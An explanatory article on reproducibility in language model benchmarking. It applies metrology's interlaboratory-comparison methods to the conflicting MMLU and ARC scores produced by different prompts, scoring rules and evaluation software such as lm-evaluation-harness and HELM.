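# Reproducibility and interlaboratory comparison in language model evaluation

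## How laboratories compare measurements, and how a language model gets a score

Language model evaluation measures what a language model can do by giving it a fixed set of questions or tasks and scoring its replies. A benchmark is such a set together with its rule for scoring answers. Developers, universities and government institutes publish benchmark scores, and their scores for the same model on the same benchmark often differ. In 2023, Meta reported that the largest version of its LLaMA model correctly answered about 63 percent of the questions in the MMLU benchmark. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, listed the same model at about 49 percent on its public leaderboard that year.

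A reader comparing LLaMA with a rival that scored 55 percent could conclude that either model is better, depending on which of LLaMA's two scores they use, and the scores alone do not show which to choose. One tester may have made a mistake. Or both may have tested the model correctly but presented the questions differently, in which case the reader needs to know how the rival's tester presented them.

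Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard methods for finding out how much laboratories disagree and why. AI researchers have begun to ask for something similar. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of AI safety research priorities on which more than 100 conference participants commented, calls metrology for precise and repeatable risk measurements an important open area.

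### From a question to a score

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, has about 14,000 four-option test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. ARC (the AI2 Reasoning Challenge), which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2018, consists of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. Testers usually report scores on its harder part, ARC-Challenge, which has 1,172 test questions. Both benchmarks are now too easy for the strongest models, but much of the published work on conflicting scores uses them.

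A harness, the software that runs a benchmark, turns each question into a prompt, the text the model receives. A typical MMLU prompt has a line naming the subject, then a few solved questions, the new question with its options lettered A to D, and the word "Answer:". The solved questions are called few-shot examples, and a prompt with five of them is called a five-shot prompt. They show the model the expected format, which matters most for a model trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions.

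A language model outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Testers turn these probabilities into an answer in two main ways. Likelihood scoring takes the most probable option as the model's choice. Generation scoring lets the model write a reply and then extracts a choice from the text. Suppose a model gives 0.25 to "B", 0.15 to "C", 0.10 to "A", 0.05 to "D" and 0.45 to "The". Likelihood scoring records B. Under generation scoring, if the harness always takes the most probable token, the reply begins with "The", and the harness has to find a choice in the resulting sentence. That sentence may end in B or C, or paraphrase an option without giving its letter.

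The harness then gives each answer one point if it matches the answer key and zero otherwise, and averages the points. Evaluators must also choose whether to average over all questions or over MMLU's 57 subject scores. The two results generally differ because some subjects have more questions than others.

A score from a limited number of questions also carries chance error. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, and the questions behave like independent draws from a large pool of similar ones, the expected size of that error, the standard error, is

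√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a model that scores 70 percent, the standard error is 0.4 points on MMLU, 1.3 points on ARC-Challenge and 4.6 points on a sample of 100 questions. LLaMA's 14-point gap is far too large for chance of this kind. The standard error is also the wrong measure for that gap, because it describes how much a score would vary with fresh questions, and testers who use the same questions are affected equally by which questions were drawn. A published score of "70 plus or minus 0.4" therefore gives no indication of how far a second tester's score will be from the first.

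### Repeatability, reproducibility and the round robin

Metrologists distinguish how well a laboratory's measurements agree with each other from how well they agree with those of other laboratories. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 1994) defines repeatability as the closeness of agreement between successive measurements of the same measurand (the quantity intended to be measured) under the same conditions. This means using the same procedure, observer, instrument and location, and repeating the measurement within a short period. Reproducibility is the closeness of agreement when conditions change. NIST adds that a valid statement of reproducibility must specify which conditions changed, which can include the method of measurement.

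ASTM, an American standards body, defines reproducibility more narrowly than NIST, limiting it to results from different laboratories, with different operators and equipment, that apply the same method to identical items (ASTM, 2013). Pavese and Charki (2018), in *Data inter-comparisons in the context of the knowledge-gaining process*, link this difference to laboratory practice, where calibration laboratories may compare results from different methods but testing laboratories generally may not. The choice of definition matters for language models. If two organisations run MMLU with different prompts and get different scores, reproducibility has failed in NIST's broad sense, but under ASTM's definition it has not been tested, because the organisations used different methods.

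Laboratories usually measure reproducibility with an interlaboratory comparison, informally called a round robin. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), in its terminology entry *interlaboratory comparison*, defines this as two or more laboratories measuring the same or similar items under conditions set in advance. A coordinator plans the exercise, obtains the items, checks that they are suitable and sends them out with instructions. The laboratories measure the items and report back, and the coordinator evaluates the results and gives each laboratory feedback. Finally, somebody acts on the findings, for instance by recommending a standard operating procedure or reporting an unsatisfactory laboratory to a regulator.

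IUPAC advises against using the name "round robin" for an interlaboratory study in formal documents. *Nomenclature of Interlaboratory Analytical Studies* (Horwitz, 1994) explains that such names cause trouble because people run these studies for different purposes, and confusion over the purpose leads to confusion over what the results mean. To test a method, a coordinator has every laboratory follow the same written protocol, so that the spread of results characterises the method. To test the laboratories, which is called proficiency testing, the coordinator compares each laboratory's result with the others or with a reference value, and each laboratory typically chooses its own method. To assign a value to a reference material, a stable substance against which other laboratories will later check their work, the coordinator needs the best laboratories and the least biased methods, and the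 result is a value with a stated uncertainty.

How to interpret a gap between two scores depends on the purpose of the comparison. If Meta and Hugging Face had followed the same protocol exactly, the 14-point gap between their scores would count heavily against the protocol. In a proficiency test, it would raise doubts about one of the testers. Neither conclusion follows here, because there was no coordinator and no common protocol.

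### Calculating the disagreement

The international standard ISO 5725 gives the usual calculations for testing a measurement method. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2021) reprints the 2019 edition of the relevant part, and the main changes listed in ISO's 2025 edition are only corrections to typos, subscripts and references. The standard models each result as the sum of the general mean, a bias specific to the laboratory, and a random error that varies from run to run.

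The repeatability variance is the average of the variances that the laboratories find within their own repeated runs. The between-laboratory variance takes more care. The laboratories' means would differ a little even if no laboratory had any bias, because each mean rests on a few noisy runs. With n runs per laboratory, this noise contributes the repeatability variance divided by n, and ISO subtracts it from the variance of the means. (If the subtraction gives a negative number, ISO sets the between-laboratory variance to zero.) The reproducibility variance is the between-laboratory variance plus the repeatability variance, which simplifies to

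reproducibility variance = variance of the laboratory means + (1 − 1/n) × repeatability variance.

Take three invented laboratories that each run the same benchmark twice on the same model.

| Laboratory | Run 1 | Run 2 | Mean | Variance within the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 72 | 71 | 2 |
| B | 75 | 77 | 76 | 2 |
| C | 64 | 66 | 65 | 2 |

The repeatability variance is 2, so the repeatability standard deviation is 1.4 points. The three means have a variance of 30.3. Adding half the repeatability variance gives a reproducibility variance of 31.3 and a reproducibility standard deviation of 5.6 points. A laboratory that looked only at its own reruns would think the measurement was four times as precise as it is.

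ASTM multiplies such deviations by 2.8 to get limits. Two results should differ by less than the limit about 95 percent of the time. Here the limit is 4 points for two runs in one laboratory and nearly 16 for two runs in different laboratories.

In a worked example from ASTM's *Conducting an Interlaboratory Study to Determine the Precision of a Test Method* (2022), eight laboratories each measure glucose in blood serum three times at each of five concentrations. At one concentration, the repeatability standard deviation is 2.75 and the reproducibility standard deviation is 3.48, so more than half of the total variance arises within the laboratories. Much of this within-laboratory variance comes from laboratory 4, which reported 138.50, 148.30 and 135.69 for the same material. ASTM tells the coordinator to find and investigate such inconsistencies before anyone relies on the final figures.

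Three laboratories are enough to illustrate the calculation but far too few for a real estimate. ASTM recommends 30 or more and does not allow a precision statement based on fewer than six. Even with six, the true reproducibility deviation could be roughly 62 to 245 percent of the estimate, according to ASTM's advice on study design. An estimate of 5.6 points would thus be compatible with anything from about 3.5 to 14. The same limits apply to joint tests of AI models by government institutes.

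### Where a language model fits, and where it does not

In an interlaboratory comparison, the "item" is the thing being tested, which here is the model. (Benchmark designers use "item" to mean a single question.) The method consists of the questions, the prompt format and the scoring rule. A run through the whole benchmark gives one test result, which is an average of outcomes scored zero or one. ASTM explicitly allows test results of this kind.

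It is harder to define a laboratory in language model evaluation. ISO treats a laboratory as a combination of operator, equipment and test site, so one site can count as several laboratories if it has several operators with independent equipment. By that standard, two teams in one company that write their own harnesses are closer to being two laboratories than two companies that use the same shared harness, such as EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness or Stanford's HELM. Pavese and Charki warn that correlated results scatter less simply because they share some systematic errors. If a shared harness parses a certain form of answer incorrectly, everyone who uses it will get the same wrong score, and their agreement will seem to confirm it.

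Good repeatability can be misleading. When a tester reruns likelihood scoring with the same model files on the same machine, the score is often identical or nearly so. The repeatability variance is then close to zero, and almost all of the reproducibility variance comes from differences between laboratories, which the tester can't measure by rerunning the test.

Laboratories that test a language model can work with more nearly identical items than laboratories that test chemical samples. Horwitz requires a homogeneous and stable material, and ISO's instructions include shipping blood samples deep-frozen with directions for thawing them. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can be copied exactly, and a laboratory can confirm in seconds that its copy matches the coordinator's. This holds only for models whose weights the developer releases. Many of the most capable models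 run only on the computers of a provider, a company that sells access to them. The provider can update the weights, add hidden instructions or change the numerical precision without changing the model's name. Two laboratories that test such a model a month apart may have tested different items, and the ISO formula would count the change as disagreement between laboratories.

Chemical measurement and language model evaluation differ most in whether a true value exists independently of the method. A chemist can weigh a known amount of glucose into a sample and check whether a laboratory recovers it. Nobody can prepare a model with a known MMLU score, because no such score exists until someone has fixed the prompt, the worked examples and the scoring rule. The method also defines some chemical properties, and Horwitz gives moisture and boiling range as examples. The moisture content of flour,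 for instance, is in practice the weight it loses when dried at a set temperature for a set time. NIST calls such a quantity a measurand defined by the measurement method. Anyone who reports one should state the method, and the uncertainty has to cover how faithfully the laboratory followed it.

Meta's 63 percent and Hugging Face's 49 percent could therefore both be correct, as measurements of two different quantities under one name. Readers, however, want to know how much the model knows about law or mathematics. If both procedures are meant to measure that, at least one is inaccurate, but we cannot tell which because there is no independent way to measure how much the model knows. Pavese and Charki point out that results can be entirely consistent and still entirely wrong, so agreement between laboratories would not settle the question either.

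Testers can find out which details of the procedure affect a score. ASTM strongly recommends a ruggedness test before any interlaboratory study. In this test, one laboratory varies the conditions, such as the temperature of a heating device, to learn which of them the written method has to control. For a benchmark, the conditions to vary are the wording of the prompt, the choice of worked examples and the rule for reading the answer.

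## How prompt wording and scoring rules change a model's score

Hugging Face ran something close to such a ruggedness test in 2023, although it only wanted to explain why its Open LLM Leaderboard put LLaMA-65B, the largest LLaMA model, so far below Meta's figure. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's harness, Meta had adapted the code that MMLU's creators published, and Stanford's HELM contained a third version of the test. Staff ran eight models through all three versions and published the scores in Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*

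### Three versions of MMLU

Each version gave the model five worked examples. The table shows how the versions differed and what four of the models scored, in percent.

| | Original code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line names the subject | yes | yes | no |
| Label before the question | none | "Question:" | "Question:" |
| Label before the options | none | none | "Choices:" |
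| What the version scored | probability of each letter | the letter the model generated | probability of each letter plus its full answer text |
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The prompts differ by only a few words, but the scoring rules differ more. The original code compares the likelihoods the model assigns to the four answer letters. HELM has the model generate an answer and gives no point if it generates anything but the correct letter.

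The harness scores a whole answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, or in practice by adding their logarithms. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* calls this the unnormalized score. It tends to favour short answers, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Suppose the right answer has four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and a wrong answer has two tokens with a probability of 0.3 each. The wrong answer scores higher, at 0.09 against about 0.06. If the harness averages the logarithms over the tokens instead, the right answer scores higher. The phrase "probability of the whole answer" can therefore refer to at least two scoring rules, which can favour different answers.

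In the leaderboard discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, users traced part of LLaMA's low score to a fault in how the harness split the prompt and the answer into tokens. The fault seemed to hurt only LLaMA models. EleutherAI merged two changes to the harness, after which LLaMA-65B scored 63.7, and Hugging Face updated its leaderboard. EleutherAI's task notes, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, describe one of the changes as a switch to the original implementation. Nobody in the thread worked out how much of the gap came from the fault and how much from the scoring rule.

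Users in the thread also mentioned separate code by Francis Yao that scored generated text. It gave LLaMA-65B about 63, matching Meta's score, but gave Falcon-40B 49, about 7 points below the original code. Anyone who had tested Yao's code only on LLaMA-65B would have thought it equivalent to the original.

### One method or three?

The three LLaMA-65B scores have a standard deviation of 8.6 points, about twenty times MMLU's standard error of 0.4.

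LLaMA-65B scored 15 points lower with the old harness than with the original code, while GPT-NeoX-20B scored 7 points higher, so no constant correction would make the two sets of scores agree. The old harness generally narrowed the gaps between models, reducing the range of their scores from 38 points to 19. Falcon-40B scored 8 points below LLaMA-65B with the original code but 4 points above it with the old harness, so the leaderboard reversed the order given by the MMLU creators' own code.

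Hugging Face ran all three versions itself, so strictly there was only one laboratory. The 8.6 points are therefore not a reproducibility deviation in ASTM's sense, which requires one method run at several laboratories.

HELM and the original code use different prompts and scoring rules, but their scores differ by at most 2.4 points on each of the eight models. For these models, it seems reasonable to treat the two implementations as one loosely specified method. The old harness was a separate method, and it had a fault.

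### Changing the format within one harness

The 2023 comparison changed the prompt, the scoring rule and the software together. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) changed the format within a single harness and gave the models no worked examples. On ARC-Challenge, they first showed the model only the question and scored the text of each answer (the cloze format), then listed the options and scored the letters, as MMLU does. On MMLU, they always listed the options and scored either the letters or the answer texts.

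| Model | ARC, options hidden, text scored | ARC, options listed, letter scored | MMLU, options listed, letter scored | MMLU, options listed, text scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 | 26.6 | 24.5 | 27.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 | 25.9 | 25.4 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5 | 42.8 | 41.3 | 39.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 72.4 | 58.6 | 48.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 | 67.1 | 59.7 |

On ARC, Mistral-7B gains 22 points from the lettered format and GPT-NeoX-20B loses 11. This is probably because letter scoring requires a model to match the right option to its letter as well as identify it. GPT-NeoX-20B scores little better than chance with letters, but it scores 38 percent in the other format, so it can identify some of the right answers. A model that can use the letters benefits from having the options side by side.

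The two MMLU columns use the same prompt and differ only in the scoring rule. Scoring the full answer text lowers Mistral-7B's score by 10 points and raises GPT-NeoX-20B's by 3. In 2023, the old harness also lowered the scores of strong models and raised those of weak ones, so the scoring rule could have produced much of that gap without the tokenization fault. Few evaluations list the options but score the full text. In a reply in *MMLU evaluation setting*, a member of a Hugging Face team wrote that this combination generally did worse than either standard format.

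Listing the answer options in the prompt may affect a model's score more than whether the score is based on probabilities or generated text. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, turned each answer option into a statement and recorded which statement each of 95 models found most probable. They also prompted the models with the same questions and listed the options. Accuracy on the statements rose slowly with model size, while accuracy on the prompted questions rose steeply and overtook it. In a control with 51 models, they listed the options in the prompt but scored the models by probability, and those scores rose with size much as the prompted answers' scores did.

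Biderman and colleagues printed a 95 percent confidence interval beside every score. Mistral-7B, for example, scored 50.1 ± 2.9 on ARC with one format and 72.4 ± 2.6 with another, and these intervals don't overlap. But a developer usually publishes one score, and its interval reflects only the choice of questions, not the choice of format. Adding questions narrows the interval but doesn't remove the effect of format or scoring. On MMLU, the intervals are less than a point either way, yet Mistral-7B's score still changes by 10 points when the scoring rule changes.

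Mixtral-8x7B scores higher than the smaller Mistral-7B in all four columns. But if one report gave Mixtral's ARC score with the options hidden (56.7) and another gave Mistral's with letters (72.4), the smaller model would appear to lead by 16 points, with intervals far from overlapping. Such mix-ups can easily happen when a paper does not state the format. Mixtral's own paper did not state it for ARC, and Biderman and colleagues found that the reported score was consistent with letter scoring but could not reproduce it with the options hidden.

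### Models tuned for chat

The models in this section's tables so far are base models, trained only to continue text. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that such models followed instructions too poorly for testers to interpret what they wrote, so it made sense to read their probabilities instead. Once developers began tuning models to hold conversations, the most probable first token became a worse guide to the answer, because a chat model may open with "Sure" whichever option it goes on to choose.

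Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, asked six chat-tuned models MMLU questions and compared the answer letter with the highest first-token probability to the answer the model then wrote. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the two differed on 51 percent of questions, and the model scored 41.0 percent on its written answers and 34.9 percent on first-token probabilities. For the second version of Mistral 7B, the scores were nearly equal, at 53.6 and 53.2 percent, even though the two methods picked different answers to one question in ten.

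The Llama model also refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject. Those refusals should count as failures if the test is meant to measure what a user would get from the model, but as missing data if it is meant to measure knowledge. In the second case, likelihood scoring can still extract an answer.

Many providers do not reveal token probabilities, so testers often have to score the answer letter a model generates. Mostly for this reason, HELM's maintainers used generated letters when they reran MMLU on 25 models in 2024. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, report differences of up to 5 points from the developers' own figures. All eight models available only through a provider scored 1.4 to 5.0 points lower in HELM than their developers had reported, while 16 of the 17 open models came within 2 points. Developers of closed models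 may have used more favourable prompts, or HELM's prompts may have suited those models badly. Claude 3, for instance, answered in full sentences until the testers added an instruction to give only a letter.

Mai and Liang wanted to use the same prompt for every model but had to make exceptions. The UK government's open collection of evaluations instead offers two versions on its *MMLU* page. It recommends a plain prompt without examples for chat-tuned models and provides the traditional five-shot prompt for base models. This is probably fairer to each kind of model, but anyone who compares a base model with its chat-tuned version is then using two methods.

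### Twenty-six configurations

In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) varied the prompt template, option order and scoring method together. Twelve open, chat-tuned models answered 3,679 four-option questions from ARC, MMLU and two other benchmarks in 26 configurations. Twenty-four configurations combined four prompt templates with six option orders and scored the answer the model generated. The other two left the options out of the prompt and scored the text of each answer by its average log-probability per token. One model, gemma4-31b, scored from 31 to 89 percent depending on the configuration, and four of the twelve models came first in at least one configuration.

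These results depend on Parupudi's premise that the configurations are "equally defensible". The two likelihood configurations are the easiest to challenge. Parupudi justifies them by saying that widely used evaluation code scores likelihoods by default. This argument is reasonable for ARC, which testers have long scored with the options hidden, but weaker for MMLU. EleutherAI's main MMLU task lists the options and scores the letters, and hiding the options requires a separately named variant. The models are also tuned for chat, and few people use a chat model by comparing the probabilities of four possible answers.

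Parupudi acknowledges that some readers would exclude the two configurations, and reports the winner and margin for all 26. Readers can use these to calculate how much of the range remains as they exclude configurations.

| Configurations kept | Range for gemma4-31b | Models that come first |
|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 31 to 89 percent (58 points) | 4 |
| 24 with generation scoring | at least 36 points | 2 |
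| 18 of those with lettered options | 74 to 89 percent (14 points) | 2 |
| 6 of those with the plain letter template | 87 to 89 percent (1 point) | 1 |

The second row is a lower bound because the list omits gemma4-31b's score whenever it finished below second place. In one such configuration, which labelled the options with digits, gemma4-31b scored at most 52.5 percent, the score of the second-place model.

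Most of the range therefore remains without likelihood scoring, but the digit template has its own problems. The harness cut every reply off after eight tokens and marked it wrong if it found no digit from 1 to 4, so a model that began by restating the question would fail even if it knew the answer. The rule for letters is also crude. It capitalises the reply before looking for a lone A, B, C or D, so it can mistake the article "a" for a choice. Parupudi leaves separating wrong answers from unreadable ones to future work. An evaluator who saw a strong model lose over 30 points when digits replaced letters would ideally read some of the replies before publishing.

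The 14-point range across the lettered templates is harder to dismiss because it is about twenty times the standard error for this many questions and comes from prompts that a careful tester might well use. Changing the order of the options had little effect on gemma4-31b's total within any one lettered template, though it changed individual answers. For about 8 percent of all questions, the model was right with the original order and wrong with at least one other.

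Parupudi calls the scoring method the most damaging of the three choices. Across the twelve models, an average of 31 percent of questions were still answered correctly when only the scoring method varied, compared with 40 percent when only the prompt template varied and 60 percent when only the option order varied. But the likelihood configurations also removed the options from the prompt, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule the way Biderman and colleagues' MMLU test does.

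### Does the sensitivity belong to the model or to the scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the sensitivity to prompts comes from crude scoring. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. With likelihood scoring, Google's Gemma 2's scores on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 28 points across the templates. When a second language model instead judged whether each written reply matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

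A judge model isn't always necessary. On a mathematics benchmark, a rule-based scorer that recognised equivalent expressions ranked the models about as consistently as the judge did. Scoring answers more accurately also doesn't remove all of the variation between prompts. On the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond, human annotators found that Gemma 2's answers were all right or all wrong across the 12 prompt templates for only 52 percent of questions. The overall score can stay steady even when many individual answers change.

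*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which introduces a mathematics benchmark, favours likelihood scoring because it avoids answer-parsing failures, involves no random sampling and is less affected by the order of the options. The first two advantages are real, but they concern repeatability. The third doesn't hold for every form of the method. Wang and colleagues shuffled the options in survey questions and found first-token choices less consistent than written answers in five of six models. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) found that the prompt template typically influences a model's raw token scores more than the question does. Likelihood scoring uses these scores directly, which may be why it magnified the differences between templates in Hua and colleagues' test.

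### When the error depends on the model

If a scoring rule took the same number of points from every model, comparisons would survive it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, work out what happens when it doesn't. They study quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and ask how it changes a model's behaviour. One of their measures is how often a model refuses harmful requests, as counted by a program that looks for refusals. Let s be the share of real refusals that the program catches, and c the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone. If both stay the same before and after quantization, then

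measured change = (s + c − 1) × true change.

With s = 0.8 and c = 0.9, a true rise of 10 points is measured as 7. The program understates the effect, but it can't create or reverse one as long as it does better than chance. Now suppose both versions refuse exactly half of the requests, but the quantized version words its refusals differently and s falls to 0.7. The measured refusal rate drops from 45 to 40 percent, although only the wording has changed.

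A model's multiple-choice score has no true value to check against, so Abbas and colleagues compared scoring rules with each other on eight small models. The effects of quantization measured by letter scoring and by whole-answer scoring had a correlation of only 0.10, while noise alone would have limited it to about 0.77. On 2,000 questions that ask the model to pick a correct answer over a false one, quantization raised SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy by 9.8 points when they scored the average log-probability of the answer text, but lowered it by 13.6 points when they scored letters. Both changes were statistically significant.

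## Shared evaluation software: lm-evaluation-harness and HELM

Laboratories can avoid most accidental differences in prompts and scoring rules by running the same code. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models and tools, created the lm-evaluation-harness in 2021 partly for this purpose. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, in 2022. Users of the harness decide which benchmarks to run and can change the prompts, whereas CRFM chose HELM's tests, metrics and prompts itself and ran them on as many prominent models as it could.

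### From a task file to a score

The harness calls each benchmark a task. A task's author usually writes it as a short configuration file that names the dataset and contains the prompt template, the type of request to send and the scoring rules. For ARC-Challenge in its traditional format, a run has four steps:

1. The harness loads a question, its answer options and the correct answer.
2. It puts the question into the template, between the words "Question:" and "Answer:".
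3. For each option, it asks the model how probable the option's text is after that prompt. A question with four options needs four requests.
4. It takes the most probable option as the model's answer, compares it with the key and averages the results over all questions.

Other tasks need other requests. Biderman and colleagues built the harness around three types.

| Request | What comes back | Typical use |
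|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | the probability of a given answer after a given prompt | multiple-choice questions |
| Perplexity | the average log-probability of the tokens in a whole text | measuring how well a model predicts ordinary writing |
| Generation | text that the model writes until it reaches a stopping point | mathematics, programming, chat models |

The code that runs the model sits behind a common interface that takes in text and returns text or a probability. Tokenization also happens behind this interface, so someone writing a task doesn't need to know how any particular model tokenizes text.

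This design makes a method easy to share and to change. In the experiment described earlier, where Mistral-7B gained 22 points on ARC, Biderman and colleagues switched formats by editing only two lines of a configuration file. Writing only "we used the lm-evaluation-harness" in a report therefore leaves much of the method unspecified.

### Versions, stored outputs and standard errors

Every task has a version number, which the developers raise whenever a change affects scores. If two laboratories report different versions, a reader knows that they may have used different methods, and can rerun the older version. The number doesn't reflect a user's private edits, so a user who makes them also has to publish the edited file.

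The harness can also save the model's output for every question. Other researchers can then apply a different scoring rule without running the model again, or check whether the model answered wrongly or the harness failed to read its answer. This would have helped with the digit-labelled prompts in Parupudi's experiment. Saved outputs matter most when a provider withdraws a model. OpenAI retired code-davinci-002 in January 2024, and Biderman and colleagues estimate that this made at least hundreds of studies irreproducible. Saved outputs would let others check the scoring in such a study, but not whether the model would give the same answers again.

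The harness prints a standard error beside most scores, calculated either with a formula like the one given earlier or by bootstrapping, which recalculates the score on many random resamples of the questions. In a later revision of their paper, Biderman and colleagues contrast this error, which comes from the choice of questions, with the variation between reruns of a model that picks its words partly at random. They show one chart of single-run scores on GPQA and another with intervals from ten runs, and the two suggest very different conclusions about which models are better. Because the harness's standard error is neither a repeatability nor a reproducibility deviation, a laboratory that wants either has to repeat the measurement.

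### The Key Problem and five recommendations

Biderman and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to what they call the Key Problem. A model can express the same answer in many ways, and no reliable automatic method can tell whether two sentences mean the same thing. The best tools for comparing meaning are language models, which are what the test is supposed to evaluate. Expert human graders are expensive and also make mistakes. Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem by restricting the answers, but they introduce the format effects described in the previous section. Programming and some mathematics tasks partly avoid it, because a computer can run the code or check the result.

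With no general solution available, the 2024 version of the paper gives evaluators five recommendations:

- Share the exact prompts and code. Prompts printed in papers are often wrong, or hard to match to the code, because authors tidy them for readers.
- Don't copy scores from another implementation unless the same code produced them. Mark any copied score clearly.
- Publish the model's outputs.
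- Read a small batch of outputs before running the full test, and look at the errors afterwards.
- Measure and report uncertainty, if possible over several runs.

The first recommendation is probably the most important, because people writing descriptions don't think to mention every detail. One ARC question has five options instead of four, and three of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark lack the example tests that the others have. Two careful programmers could easily handle these cases differently.

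### What the harness can test today

Version 0.4.13 of lm-evaluation-harness was released at the end of August 2026. The project's documentation, *Language Model Evaluation Harness* (Gao, Tow and colleagues, 2024, updated 2026), lists more than 60 benchmarks with hundreds of subtasks and variants. It also describes two situations in which scores from different users of the harness may not be comparable.

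Several programs can run the same model weights, and their outputs don't always match. vLLM, which is popular for its speed, occasionally gives different outputs from Hugging Face's library, which the harness's developers treat as the reference implementation. They supply a script for checking vLLM against it. A laboratory should therefore report which program ran the model as well as the task version.

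The second situation is testing closed models whose interfaces don't return token probabilities. The harness can send only generation requests to the chat interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can't run the traditional ARC task on them, because that task needs those probabilities. A tester who wants to compare such a model with an open one has to use a generation task for both. Otherwise, the difference in scores could partly reflect the difference in method.

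### HELM's common setup

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) listed what an evaluation ought to cover before choosing datasets. They defined a scenario by its task, subject area and language, such as answering questions about news in English. For each of 16 core scenarios, they aimed to measure seven things: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They measured 98 of the 112 resulting combinations. Another 26 scenarios tested particular skills and risks, such as reasoning and disinformation.

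HELM tested 30 models from 12 organisations, generally with the same prompts and five worked examples. Before HELM, the average model had published results on 17.9 percent of the core scenarios, even counting results obtained under quite different conditions. The original papers for Google's T5 and an Anthropic model had no dataset in common. HELM raised the average to 96.0 percent. The work took 4,939 runs, about 19,500 hours of GPU time and $38,001 in fees to providers.

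These figures measure how many models were scored under the same conditions. They do not show whether a second laboratory would get the same scores, because one team did all the testing. Liang and colleagues also warn that a common prompt may suit some models better than others. They kept their prompts simple to encourage developers to build models that respond well to plain language.

Stanford CRFM later published narrower leaderboards, one for long documents in September 2025 and one for Arabic that December. The Arabic leaderboard combines seven benchmarks and compares models with their "thinking" modes switched off. Models that can't switch off thinking are excluded, so the common setup affected which models CRFM could compare as well as how they scored. The company Arabic.AI helped produce the leaderboard, and its model came first. CRFM publishes every request and response, so readers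 can check that result.

Publishing everything doesn't prevent errors, however. A June 2026 erratum to Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) reports that a bug affected the leaderboard's first version, released almost six months earlier. If the bug was in the code, rerunning that code would not have exposed it.

HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to the software's documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. Under CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, HELM has no fixed release schedule and its maintainers no longer actively support research collaborations. The existing leaderboards remain online, but according to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, CRFM plans no new evaluations for them.

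### HELM's MMLU scores and the developers' own

HELM's 2024 rerun of MMLU on 25 models is one of the few large comparisons of a single outside laboratory's scores with those reported by many developers. All eight closed models scored lower in HELM than their developers had reported, by an average of 3.1 points. Of the 17 open models, 13 scored higher in HELM, and the average difference across all 17 was an increase of 0.5 points.

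Gaps of this size can change a ranking. Claude 2.1 led Qwen1.5-72B by 78.5 to 77.5 in the developers' figures but trailed it by 73.5 to 77.4 in HELM.

Mai and Liang name several possible causes of the gaps. Many developers don't disclose their full prompts. OpenAI and Google tested versions of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 that outsiders can't use. Some interfaces also reject standard prompts. Claude 2 models, for instance, accepted only text formatted as a dialogue. The table lists some of the gaps alongside the testing differences that Mai and Liang mention for each model.

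| Model | Developer | HELM | Gap | Specific difference in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5 | 73.5 | −5.0 | interface required a dialogue format |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 86.4 | 82.4 | −4.0 | developer tested a private version |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 56.6 | −3.5 | none mentioned |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 81.2 | 78.6 | −2.6 | developer tested a private version |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8 | 84.6 | −2.2 | HELM added an instruction |
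| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 71.8 | 70.0 | −1.8 | none mentioned |

GPT-4's private version and Claude 2.1's dialogue format are unlikely to explain their gaps, because Mistral 7B has a gap of similar size and anyone can download its weights. Undisclosed prompts could account for all six gaps, as could HELM's use of generated letters, which penalises a model that answers in sentences. Most of the open models also seem to be base models, which are well suited to prompts with worked examples, while the closed ones are tuned to follow instructions.

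Each model has only one score from its developer and one from HELM, and the two evaluations may have differed in several ways. Separating the causes would require changing one at a time. For example, if OpenAI released its MMLU prompts, CRFM could rerun GPT-4 with them. Any part of the gap that closed would be due to the prompts, and the private version would become a better explanation for the rest.

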